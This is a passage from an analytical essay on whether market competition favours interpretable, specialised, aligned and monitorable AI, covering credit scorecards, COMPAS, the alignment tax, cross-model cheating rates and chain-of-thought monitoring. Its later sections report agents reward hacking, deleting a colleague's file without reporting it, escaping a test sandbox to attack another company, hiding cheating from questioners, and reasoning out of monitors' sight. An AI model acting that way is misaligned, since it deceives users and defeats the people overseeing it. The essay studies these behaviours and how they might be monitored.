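Lenders have less need of such methods if scorecards are just as accurate, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for years that they usually are. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for tabular data, meaning rows and columns whose entries are meaningful on their own, such as income or number of late payments. One of her examples is a contest that the credit-scoring company FICO ran in 2018. The organisers asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then to explain it. One team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize,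 and Rudin reports that the black boxes were no more accurate.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, describes a similar earlier result at the company, quoting Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores there around 2000. A colleague had built a neural network with 2,000 connections, and Hoadley's large scorecard slightly outperformed it on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman replied that this was an exception, but conceded that interpretability was "a sellable item" for clients who like to know what is going on.

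Rudin traces such results to noisy outcomes. Whether somebody repays a loan depends partly on a future illness or job loss that appears in no application form, so even the best possible model makes many mistakes. When much of the outcome is unpredictable, many different models come close to the best achievable accuracy. Rudin, following Breiman, calls this the Rashomon effect. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably contains a simple one. Finding that model is not guaranteed and can be computationally hard, although faster algorithms have made the search manageable for many datasets.

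By the same reasoning, simple models should fail where there is little noise to limit more complicated ones. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, for example, and neural networks dominate in vision and language. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) similarly reports that neural networks do better when datasets are very large and nobody has defined useful features, while methods based on decision trees generally beat them on tabular data. This only partly favours inspectable systems, because the strongest tree-based methods add up hundreds of trees, too many for anyone to follow at once.

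The accuracy lost by using a simpler model varies even within tabular data. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compares several additive models, which score each input or pair of inputs separately and then add up the scores. In predicting diabetes from health indicators, plain logistic regression did almost as well as the best additive model. Their AUCs, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen person with diabetes above a randomly chosen person without it, were 0.825 and 0.832. In predicting bicycle hire, a plain linear model had a typical error of 142, compared with 49 for an additive model that included pairs of inputs, presumably because the effect of the hour depends on whether people are going to work.

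Koike's main complaint is that these additive models are interpretable in name only, because researchers have competed to make them more accurate and the curves they learn have become too jagged for a practitioner to check against common sense. Koike's remedy restricts each component to a single smooth hill or valley. This barely reduces accuracy on the diabetes data, but on bicycle hire it raises the error from 49 to 66. Hendrycks's trend therefore continues even among models designed for inspection, whenever researchers judge them by accuracy alone.

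Accuracy on a fixed dataset also leaves out one benefit of inspection. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York from records going back to the 1880s. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Because the engineers could read the simple models, they noticed errors in the data and corrected false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had. A company that buys a finished black box doesn't get that improvement and probably never learns it was available.

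### Why opaque products sell anyway

COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will commit another crime, has succeeded even though it is not noticeably accurate. *Psychological AI* reports that American courts have consulted it for more than a million defendants. Its vendor does not publish the formula.

Researchers have tested COMPAS on records from Broward County, Florida, by comparing its predictions with who was arrested again within two years. Rudin prints a rival model in full. It predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. It predicts no new arrest for everyone else. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) found that short lists of rules like this one were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, a difference well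 within the margin of error. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* found that COMPAS was right 65% of the time, a standard statistical model 68%, and ordinary people 64%. These people read a short description of each defendant and learned after each guess whether they had been right. Always predicting no new arrest would have been right about 55% of the time.

These results cover one county, and arrests are an imperfect record of crimes. But the results fit Rudin's theory well. Human behaviour over two years is very noisy, so sophisticated models predict it little better than simple ones.

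COMPAS is a slightly awkward example of an opaque system, because its makers understand how it works but have not disclosed this to the courts. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests a fairly simple formula, which would count as interpretable if the company published it. Critics often point to its questionnaire of more than 130 items, but the vendor replied in 2018 that only six inputs determine the risk score.

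The secrecy helps explain the sales. A seller can charge licence fees for a hidden formula for years, but not for three rules that fit on an index card, because any court could copy them. Sellers in this market therefore have a reason to avoid the simple model even if they know it is as good.

Buyers have their own reasons for choosing opaque models. Many assume that a complicated program must be more accurate. Rudin reproduces a chart from the US military's research agency in which accuracy rises as interpretability falls, and points out that it isn't based on any data. An interpretable model also takes more work to build, because someone who knows the field has to decide what its users will find intelligible, whereas almost any analyst can quickly produce a black box with standard software. And a wrong score harms the defendant rather than the court or the vendor.

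Rudin suggests two remedies. The stronger would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The weaker would require sellers to report how well interpretable methods perform on the same task. The weaker rule seems better, because it would give buyers the comparison they lack without a regulator having to decide what counts as interpretable. However, it would do little to change the choices of buyers who are not harmed by a system's mistakes.

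### Many bounded services or one agent?

Credit scorecards are specialised as well as inspectable. Specialisation can make a system safer in a different way, by limiting what it can do. If a program can only assess loans, the harm it can cause is mostly limited to the effects of bad assessments.

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the best-known case for specialised systems in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected something like an economy of AI services, rather than the single system pursuing its own long-term goals that people who worry about advanced AI often imagine. One service would translate, another would design circuits, and another would check the circuits for faults. Each would have a bounded task, a budget and a point at which it stopped. When customers needed a new service, existing ones would help engineers develop it. Together, the services could eventually do anything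 a superhuman general system could, although none would need goals beyond its current job.

Drexler argues that customers pay for specific tasks. Somebody who wants a bridge designed doesn't need a program that can also discuss politics, and engineers find a bounded component easier to test and replace. If he is right, developers have no commercial reason to build dangerous general systems, and safety comes at no extra cost.

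The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued the opposite in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool gives advice and waits for a person to act on it, while an agent acts on its own. Branwen argued that this wait puts tools at an economic disadvantage. A share-trading program that asked permission for every trade would lose to one that did not, and as AI gets faster, the human becomes the slowest part of more and more processes. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look at, which experiment to run or how long to think will learn more from the same resources. AlphaZero, for example, beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions, because it was better at choosing which ones to examine.

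AlphaZero also shows that a system can act on its own without being general, since it chooses its own moves but only plays board games. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls it the first program to show that a method could be both general and strong, because the same algorithm mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. But Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so Drexler could fairly cite it as an example of general research producing specialised services.

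Since then, developers have mostly built the kind of systems Branwen predicted. The leading products of 2026 are general-purpose models that browse the web, write and run programs, and work for hours without supervision. These models still use the kind of specialised services Drexler described, constantly calling on search engines, databases and other bounded software. But Drexler underestimated the value of having one system that understands a vaguely worded request and decides which services to use, the role he most wanted people to keep.

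*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals and take no actions. It would build theories to explain what it observes and answer questions with probabilities attached. On its own, such a system would face the disadvantage that Branwen described. But the paper also proposes using it as a guardrail. An agent would suggest an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and software would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit.

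A non-agentic system that checks agents' actions can be useful without beating agents in the market, as long as companies accept the delay and the blocked actions. They might do so willingly when the harm would fall on themselves, but somebody would probably have to require it when the harm would fall on strangers. It is also uncertain whether anyone can build a predictor that has no goals of its own and is strong enough to judge a very capable agent.

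### How specialised models have fared

Finance provided an early test. In March 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data, announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text came from the company's financial archive. BloombergGPT did better on financial tasks than general models of similar size, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. Later that year, Li and colleagues compared the two in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On a set of questions that require calculations from company reports, GPT-4 answered about 76% correctly and BloombergGPT about 43%. BloombergGPT was still better at identifying the names of people and companies.

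GPT-4 was probably much larger than Bloomberg's model and had cost far more to train, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of specialisation. That hardly matters to a company deciding what to build, because a general model can attract a much bigger budget. Its developer spreads the expense across industries, and Bloomberg could not match that budget from finance alone.

General models also overtook specialised ones in competition mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They earned 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took days. A year later, general-purpose language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the problems in ordinary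 English and each earned 35 points, a gold-medal score, within the contest's time limit.

General-purpose models have since gone far beyond school contests. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, as Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) describes. That autumn people used such models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. An engineer used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours, according to AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Few companies would have paid for an AI system that specialised in Napoleonic ciphers, but a general model already had some of the French, military history, guesswork and programming that the task combines.

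AlphaFold is the strongest example of a specialised system that has held its own. DeepMind's system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. In 2020 it won a blind contest by a wide margin, with many predictions about as accurate as laboratory measurements. DeepMind and a European research institute have since published predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold had advantages that BloombergGPT lacked. Biologists had spent decades depositing measured structures in a public archive, the designers built knowledge about proteins into the network, and training a general model on more internet text would not have enabled it to do the same job.

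Stockfish, a specialised chess engine that nobody can fully explain, still regularly wins the main championships for chess engines. The 2026 announcement of Stockfish 19 reports a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. A general-purpose model that needs the best move in a difficult position would do well to run Stockfish and copy its answer. Stockfish's success is therefore evidence for specialised systems but against inspectable ones. AlphaFold is another specialised system that nobody can fully explain. Chemists trust its better predictions because they can compare them with measurements.

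### The cost of a small model

Most specialised systems do routine work, such as sorting invoices or routing complaints, and their main advantage is price. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia, estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion. It argues that much of AI agents' work consists of repetitive, narrow steps that a small model can learn, so a company could use a large model only for the steps that need one.

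Whether switching to a specialised model is worth the trouble depends on volume. If a general-purpose model costs a tenth of a cent per document and a small specialised one costs a twentieth of that, a firm with a million documents a day would cut its daily bill from $1,000 to $50 and save almost $350,000 a year. A firm with a thousand a day would save about $350 a year, which would not pay for a week of an engineer's time.

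The specialised model's cost advantage may not last. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, general-purpose models would eliminate a 20-fold cost advantage in about 14 months if the specialised model were not updated. Its owner can retrain it on a newer and cheaper base, but must then pay for the specialisation again and consider each time whether the latest general model has become cheap enough to use unaltered.

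A small specialised model can still be opaque, since a network with 7 billion parameters is about as unreadable as one with 100 billion. Its safety advantage is that the company can limit what it has access to and test it on nearly everything it will handle in use.

### Which tasks leave room for each kind

Inspectable models have the best chance where people already understand the inputs and luck keeps any model from being very accurate, as in predicting loan defaults, reoffending and many medical risks. Even there, buyers must stand to lose something by not using one. American lenders do, because the law requires them to give reasons for refusing credit. Courts have little to lose, and they have paid for a secret risk score even though a few published rules can predict reoffending about as accurately.

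Specialised systems need a task that stays the same long enough to repay the cost of building them. It also helps if the data are unlike anything in a general model's training and if success is easy to measure. Protein structure prediction and chess meet all three conditions. Financial analysis is less specialised than it looks. It consists largely of reading and arithmetic, so every improvement in general models also made them better at finance.

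Inspectable software can also survive by checking the work of an opaque system. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both released AI-written proofs of a major conjecture about the limits of computation, including versions for Lean, a program that verifies each logical step. Mathematicians do not have to understand how a model found a proof if a program with published rules confirms that it is valid. Competition does not threaten Lean, because better proof-writing models produce more proofs for it to check.

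Most tasks people now give AI cannot be checked this way. Nothing like Lean can confirm that a business plan is sound or that an agent managing a company's accounts unsupervised acted honestly. No scorecard can do these tasks either, so buyers can choose only among large neural networks. Any transparency has to come from what those models write about their reasoning or from research into their internal workings.

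## Does aligning a model make it less competitive?

Even when every product is a large neural network, buyers can still favour those that behave well. Whether competition helps these systems depends largely on the size of the alignment tax. Estimates differ widely, partly because researchers have measured different kinds of alignment. Training models to follow users' instructions made them much better products, but training them to refuse dangerous requests has often made them worse at other tasks.

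### How language models became saleable

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, was a raw language model, so a customer who typed in a question might get more questions back. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI fixed this. Forty contractors supplied examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the researchers trained a second network to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers adjusted GPT-3 by trial and error until it produced answers that the second network scored highly, and they called the result InstructGPT.

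The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should only use information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. A model a hundredth of the size is far cheaper to run, so the tax for this kind of alignment was heavily negative.

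InstructGPT lost some ability on standard tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the final stage removed most of that loss, and the contractors liked the answers just as much. The standard tests were also a poor guide to what customers wanted. Ouyang and colleagues trained two other versions of GPT-3, each on a large collection of test-like language tasks. Against a common baseline, the contractors preferred each of those versions less than 30% of the time and InstructGPT 73% of the time.

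In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tested a simpler method. They put 14 invented conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before each user's request, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The small models did worse on coding and language tests, presumably because the long preamble interfered with the tasks, but the large ones performed about the same with or without it. This was an encouraging sign that the alignment tax shrinks as models grow. However, a preamble is a very mild intervention, and none of the conversations included a refusal to help with something dangerous, so the experiment reveals little about the alignment tax from refusals.

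### Taxes on performance, development and deployment

Jan Leike, who co-led the InstructGPT team, divided the alignment tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. The performance tax is the ability a model loses when it is aligned, the development tax is the money and effort spent aligning it, and the time-to-deployment tax is the delay that alignment adds before release.

Leike proposed measuring the performance tax by the extra computing needed to make up for the ability lost to alignment. If an aligned model matches an unaligned one only when it attempts every task twice and keeps the better answer, it needs twice the computing, a tax of 100%. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, the tax is 30%. (Leike gives 40%, which includes the one attempt that the unaligned model would also have made on the harder tasks.) Leike thinks even a 10%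 tax might be prohibitive, because business customers can switch to a competitor's model very easily.

Leike guessed that aligning InstructGPT cost roughly 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. According to Papermap, an online guide to the InstructGPT paper, the trial-and-error stage used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. Most of the money went to people and software, and that expense would have been about the same for a model ten times larger. The development tax therefore becomes a smaller share of the budget as models get bigger.

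The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 and fell to about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Leike did not expect these savings to last, because people will struggle to judge the work of more capable models and developers will need new training methods. A model can also fail its alignment tests after the developer has paid for everything else. This happened in September 2026 to a model that OpenAI had planned to release in October.

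Leike also gave an example of an alignment tax that may have led customers to choose competing products. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, had fewer restrictions at launch, and more people adopted them. Leike warned that the products also differed in other ways. For example, Stable Diffusion was free to download.

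### The safety tax on reasoning models

More recent measurements concern reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. *SAVeR²* (2026) precisely defines what researchers in this area call the safety tax. If J(θ₀) is a model's performance on reasoning tasks before safety training and J(θ) is its performance afterwards, the change is Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀). The tax is the size of the drop when Δ is negative, and zero otherwise. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, which assumes that there is always a loss rather than leaving that to be measured.

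Safety training can greatly reduce a model's reasoning accuracy. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes experiments on open models whose reasoning training had made them more willing to help with harmful requests. Training them to be safe again with DirectRefusal, a dataset whose examples turn harmful requests down almost at once, lowered average accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks by 15.16 points for a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.64 for another model, LIMO. A different dataset, SafeChain, reduced accuracy less but also did less to make the models safe.

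One explanation for the loss of reasoning ability is that safety examples usually come from a different model or from human writers, so a model trained on them also learns an unfamiliar way of reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested rewriting the examples to resemble the model's own output before training. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% with R1-ACT, and the models remained as safe. Models lost more ability the further the examples were from their own style. These gains are relative to models that had already lost reasoning ability through ordinary safety training, so they do not show that the loss has disappeared.

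*SAVeR²* reports a method meant to remove the alignment tax altogether. The model first learns to reason about safety. The researchers then pick training examples of moderate difficulty and reward the model for responses that can be checked automatically. They say this makes the model safer without reducing its general ability. Earlier methods, such as merging the parameters of models from before and after alignment, reduced the tax but left a slight loss, according to the 2025 survey.

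The 15-point drop in the *Safety Tax* experiments is probably larger than what leading developers see. The experiments added safety training to a finished reasoning model, whereas a company that controls the whole process can train for safety and reasoning at once. But even a small loss is unwelcome to customers who would never have asked for help with a weapon. They have to put up with the refusals, while most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been harmed.

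### Do more capable agents cheat less?

Agents that work unsupervised can also let the customer down directly by taking a shortcut that makes a task look finished, which researchers call reward hacking. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. The table combines its figures with others from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

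| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
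| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order near the top means little, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between top and bottom is far too large to be due to chance. At least, a developer does not have to choose between a strong agent and one that rarely cheats, since the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic are strong agents that rarely cheat.

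It is less clear that capability itself improves behaviour. Newer models cheated less than older ones from the same company, with Claude Opus 5.5 well below Opus 5 and the Gemini 4 models far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. But companies also change their training between versions, so the improvement may have little to do with capability. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how often models broke the rules of its hacking tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model sometimes tried to cheat, and that more capable models did so neither more nor less often. According to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the findings, the rates were 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, differences small enough to be chance. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI concluded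 that training methods strongly affect cheating, which seems right and means that a more capable model will not automatically behave better.

The ranking also depends on the kind of misbehaviour. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, to make the agent work against its user. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks, according to Faisal, although they cheated more than OpenAI's. A customer worried about attacks by outsiders might reasonably choose a different model from a customer worried about shoddy work.

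None of this shows that customers prefer better-behaved models. Gray Swan did not measure sales, and customers could not have consulted its tracker before it existed. OpenAI and Anthropic have large revenues and relatively well-behaved models, but the revenue may explain the behaviour, since richer companies can afford more alignment work. Showing that customers reward honesty would require evidence that they moved towards models that cheat less when prices and abilities were similar. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

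### What customers notice

Many people in the industry argue that alignment is part of capability. An agent that ignores its instructions or fakes its results is a bad product, so companies will fix it for the same reason they fix any other defect. *The case for a negative alignment tax* challenges the common assumption that the alignment tax is at best zero, since aligning a model may benefit the company. InstructGPT is a strong example, but its customers could see the improvement. Customers may not notice how a model treats other people or what it does when nobody is checking.

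Alignment can have a negative tax overall even when one part of it has a positive tax. Suppose that following instructions makes a model worth $30 more to each customer and that protecting strangers makes it worth $5 less. The fully aligned model is worth $25 more than the raw one, so its developer can truthfully say that alignment pays. But a competitor's model trained only to follow instructions is worth $30 more than the raw one. Leike makes a similar point about InstructGPT, whose popularity with the people who rated it doesn't measure the tax from content restrictions.

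An agent can satisfy its customer while harming someone else. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The user got the space they had asked for. The people harmed were colleagues, who could complain to the same employer, but the victim can also be a separate company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer.

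Cheating that harms the customer can also go unnoticed. AISI found that models often failed to admit cheating when asked, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when a customer makes only superficial checks. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat, so a company that catches one agent cheating may still have others that cheat.

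Public complaints suggest which faults customers notice. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from programming sites and online forums. About 43% describe agents that did more than they should have, and 17% describe destructive actions such as deleting files. Only 6% mention reward hacking, and 1.2% mention tampering with tests. The reports are not a representative sample, and a language model sorted them into categories. Still, customers are more likely to notice a deleted folder than a test that an agent has quietly rewritten so that it passes.

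Companies might fix hidden faults by accident while working on visible ones. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways. If cheating leads to more serious misbehaviour, a developer that eliminates cheating to please customers also protects everyone else. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) shows that a model can avoid cheating entirely, at least in tests. It gave 13 leading models chances to skip checks or tamper with the code that graded them, and at least one, a Claude model, never did either.

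The danger is that a developer removes only the cheating it can detect. InstructGPT learned from what 40 contractors liked, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that this aligned it with those people's stated preferences, not with human values in general. This kind of training can also produce sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and users may prefer such a model to an honest one.

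### Would an imitator copy the alignment?

When one company builds a successful aligned model, others will try to copy it. On one view, they will probably copy the alignment too, because they also want a model that behaves well, and repeating a method that worked is easier and less risky than inventing another. If so, aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to coexist for long, and it matters a great deal whether the first developer gets alignment right. But an imitator can leave out anything that costs money but doesn't improve the product.

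Events around 2022 fit the objection fairly well. Leike lists ChatGPT, Google DeepMind's Sparrow and Anthropic's assistant as systems built using much the same steps as InstructGPT. Those steps made models more useful, so competitors had a strong reason to adopt them. The makers of Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had much less reason to adopt DALL·E 2's restrictions, and launched with fewer.

Developers can also copy a competitor by downloading its finished model, if the weights are open. The copy comes with whatever alignment the original has, but further training can unintentionally weaken it. In the *Safety Tax* experiments, training models to reason better made them less safe, and restoring their safety made them less accurate. A developer who improves a copied model may therefore have to align it again and lose some accuracy.

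In the 2026 work on rewriting safety examples, those unlike a model's own output did the most damage to its reasoning. A company that copies a competitor's refusals word for word may therefore weaken its model's reasoning more than the competitor did. The rewriting method should reduce that damage, and imitators can use it too because the researchers published it.

Some buyers of open-weight models want them to be aligned already when they download them. In an interview reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter gave the example of a business that runs such a model itself, offers it to its staff, and needs it to be reasonably well aligned from the start. Kolter hopes that public scores will lead developers to compete on safety as well as ability. A business like this has good reason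 to avoid an agent that cheats in 44% of its runs, but much less reason to pay for safeguards against helping someone make a chemical weapon.

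## Will competition make language models easier or harder to understand?

Customers who cannot judge a model's alignment themselves still benefit if its developer can find out why it behaves as it does. The developer of a large neural network can read the reasoning that the model writes down or study the numbers inside it. Developers adopted written reasoning because it improved models' answers, and they may abandon it if models answer better without it. Research on the numbers inside models began as science, and its supporters hope it can become a business.

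### Why models began to reason in words

A language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. To choose each word, it passes lists of numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, a result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out as text and then takes that text as input. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of steps that each depend on the one before has to pass through the chain of thought, the text that the model uses like scratch paper.

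Language models are much more accurate when they write out their reasoning before answering. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, trained GPT-2, a small early model, on school maths problems. It solved 16.5% when it had to answer immediately and 42.9% when it wrote out the steps. Developers wanted gains like this, so they built reasoning models by rewarding whatever chains of thought led to correct answers. They were not trying to make the models transparent, but people could usually follow the reasoning because the models had learned to write from human text.

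This written reasoning turned out to be very useful for supervision. According to Korbak and colleagues, models that exploit a flaw in a test or obey instructions hidden in a web page often write that they are doing so, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". A second program can read the reasoning and stop an action before it happens. The stronger method for language models happened to be the more readable one, whereas Stockfish's developers had to give up readable scoring to get a stronger chess program.

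A model's written reasoning is still an incomplete record of how it reaches its answers, and training can make that record less faithful. Korbak and colleagues also distinguish tasks so hard that a model needs to write down its reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to. Monitoring is more reliable for the hard tasks, but nobody knows whether the most harmful actions are hard enough to require written reasoning. As models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down, fewer tasks will require them to write.

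### How a model can reason without words

Latent reasoning deliberately removes the written reasoning. Coconut, a method from Hao and colleagues at Meta, changes one step in how a model works. Normally, the top layer produces a list of numbers that summarises the work so far. The model turns this list into a probability for every word in its vocabulary, picks a word, and feeds the numbers that represent that word into the bottom layer. Picking a single word discards much of the information in the original list.

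After reading the question, a model using Coconut feeds the list of numbers from its top layer straight back into its bottom layer, without first turning it into a word. It repeats this a fixed number of times, then returns to ordinary text and writes its answer. Hao and colleagues call each of these lists a continuous thought.

The method could save computation because many of the words in a written argument are only there for grammar, and producing a continuous thought takes about as much computation as producing a word. A continuous thought can also keep several possibilities open. In one logic puzzle, the model had four possible routes and at first rated one highest, at 33%. A step later it gave 87% to a continuation of a different route. A model reasoning in words might have followed the route it rated highest at first and got stuck.

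*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared written reasoning with two later latent methods, CODI (2025) and SIM-CoT (2026), using a model with about a billion parameters. The table gives the share of correct answers in both studies.

| Study and task | No reasoning | Latent reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, school maths | 16.5% | 34.1% (Coconut) | 42.9% |
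| Hao and colleagues, logic puzzles | 76.7% | 97.0% (Coconut) | 77.5% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, school maths | 25.5% | 55.5% (CODI), 56.1% (SIM-CoT) | 61.9% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, common-sense questions | 68.3% | 66.4% (CODI), 64.4% (SIM-CoT) | 62.9% |

In maths, latent reasoning required less computation than written reasoning but was less accurate. Coconut generated about 8 items per problem, counting continuous thoughts and words, compared with 25 for written reasoning. The later methods came closer to the accuracy of written reasoning, though they started from a different model.

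Coconut's win on the logic puzzles seems to come mostly from its training schedule, which replaced written reasoning steps with continuous thoughts one at a time. When Hao and colleagues kept the schedule but put meaningless filler in place of the continuous thoughts, the model still scored 96.6%. The results on common-sense questions don't support latent reasoning either, because models did best on those with no reasoning at all.

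Latent reasoning also makes training more expensive. A model can learn from all the words of a written solution at once because they already exist, but it has to compute continuous thoughts one after another, which uses parallel hardware inefficiently. On this evidence, a company would not abandon written reasoning to get better answers, but it might do so for simple, high-volume work to make the model cheaper to run.

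### Can anyone monitor a model that reasons in numbers?

Ferreira and colleagues also tested how much harder a model is to supervise without its written reasoning. They added a hint to each question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is 1020, and checked whether the hint changed the model's answer. Monitors then had to judge from the hinted run alone whether the model had relied on the hint.

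Written reasoning helped monitors on maths problems. When a hint had changed the model's answer, that answer contradicted the last step of the working 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Written reasoning gave monitors no advantage on common-sense questions, because a model can find a plausible argument for almost any answer. The best monitor for most tasks and models was a probe, a small program trained to recognise a particular behaviour from a model's internal numbers. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more than whether the reasoning was written or latent.

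That is encouraging, but it does not make written reasoning unnecessary. The models were tiny, and the researchers had trained them to rely on hints. The probes also did much worse on an unfamiliar set of common-sense questions. The probe for SIM-CoT scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, and the probe for the model with written reasoning scored 0.76. A probe also needs training examples of the behaviour it should detect, whereas a person reading a chain of thought may notice a problem nobody had thought to look for. Customers usually cannot use probes, because developers seldom give them access to a model's internals.

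### The monitorability tax

A developer can keep a model's reasoning readable if it is willing to pay for it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour, covering 24 settings. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. The extra training that produces reasoning models did little harm to monitorability in the two large training runs that OpenAI examined.

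OpenAI then trained models of different sizes, the largest with roughly 100 times the computing of the smallest, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that used long reasoning could nearly match a large one that used short reasoning, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for the extra computing per run and the slight loss of ability that come with choosing the small model.

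Suppose a large model uses 10 units of computing per word and writes 100 words before it answers, for a total of 1,000 units. A small model uses 1 unit per word but needs 1,300 words to do nearly as well, so its answer takes 30% more computing. The customer may also wait longer, which OpenAI left out of its comparison. If Leike is right that even a 10% alignment tax might drive business customers away, few companies would voluntarily accept a 30% tax.

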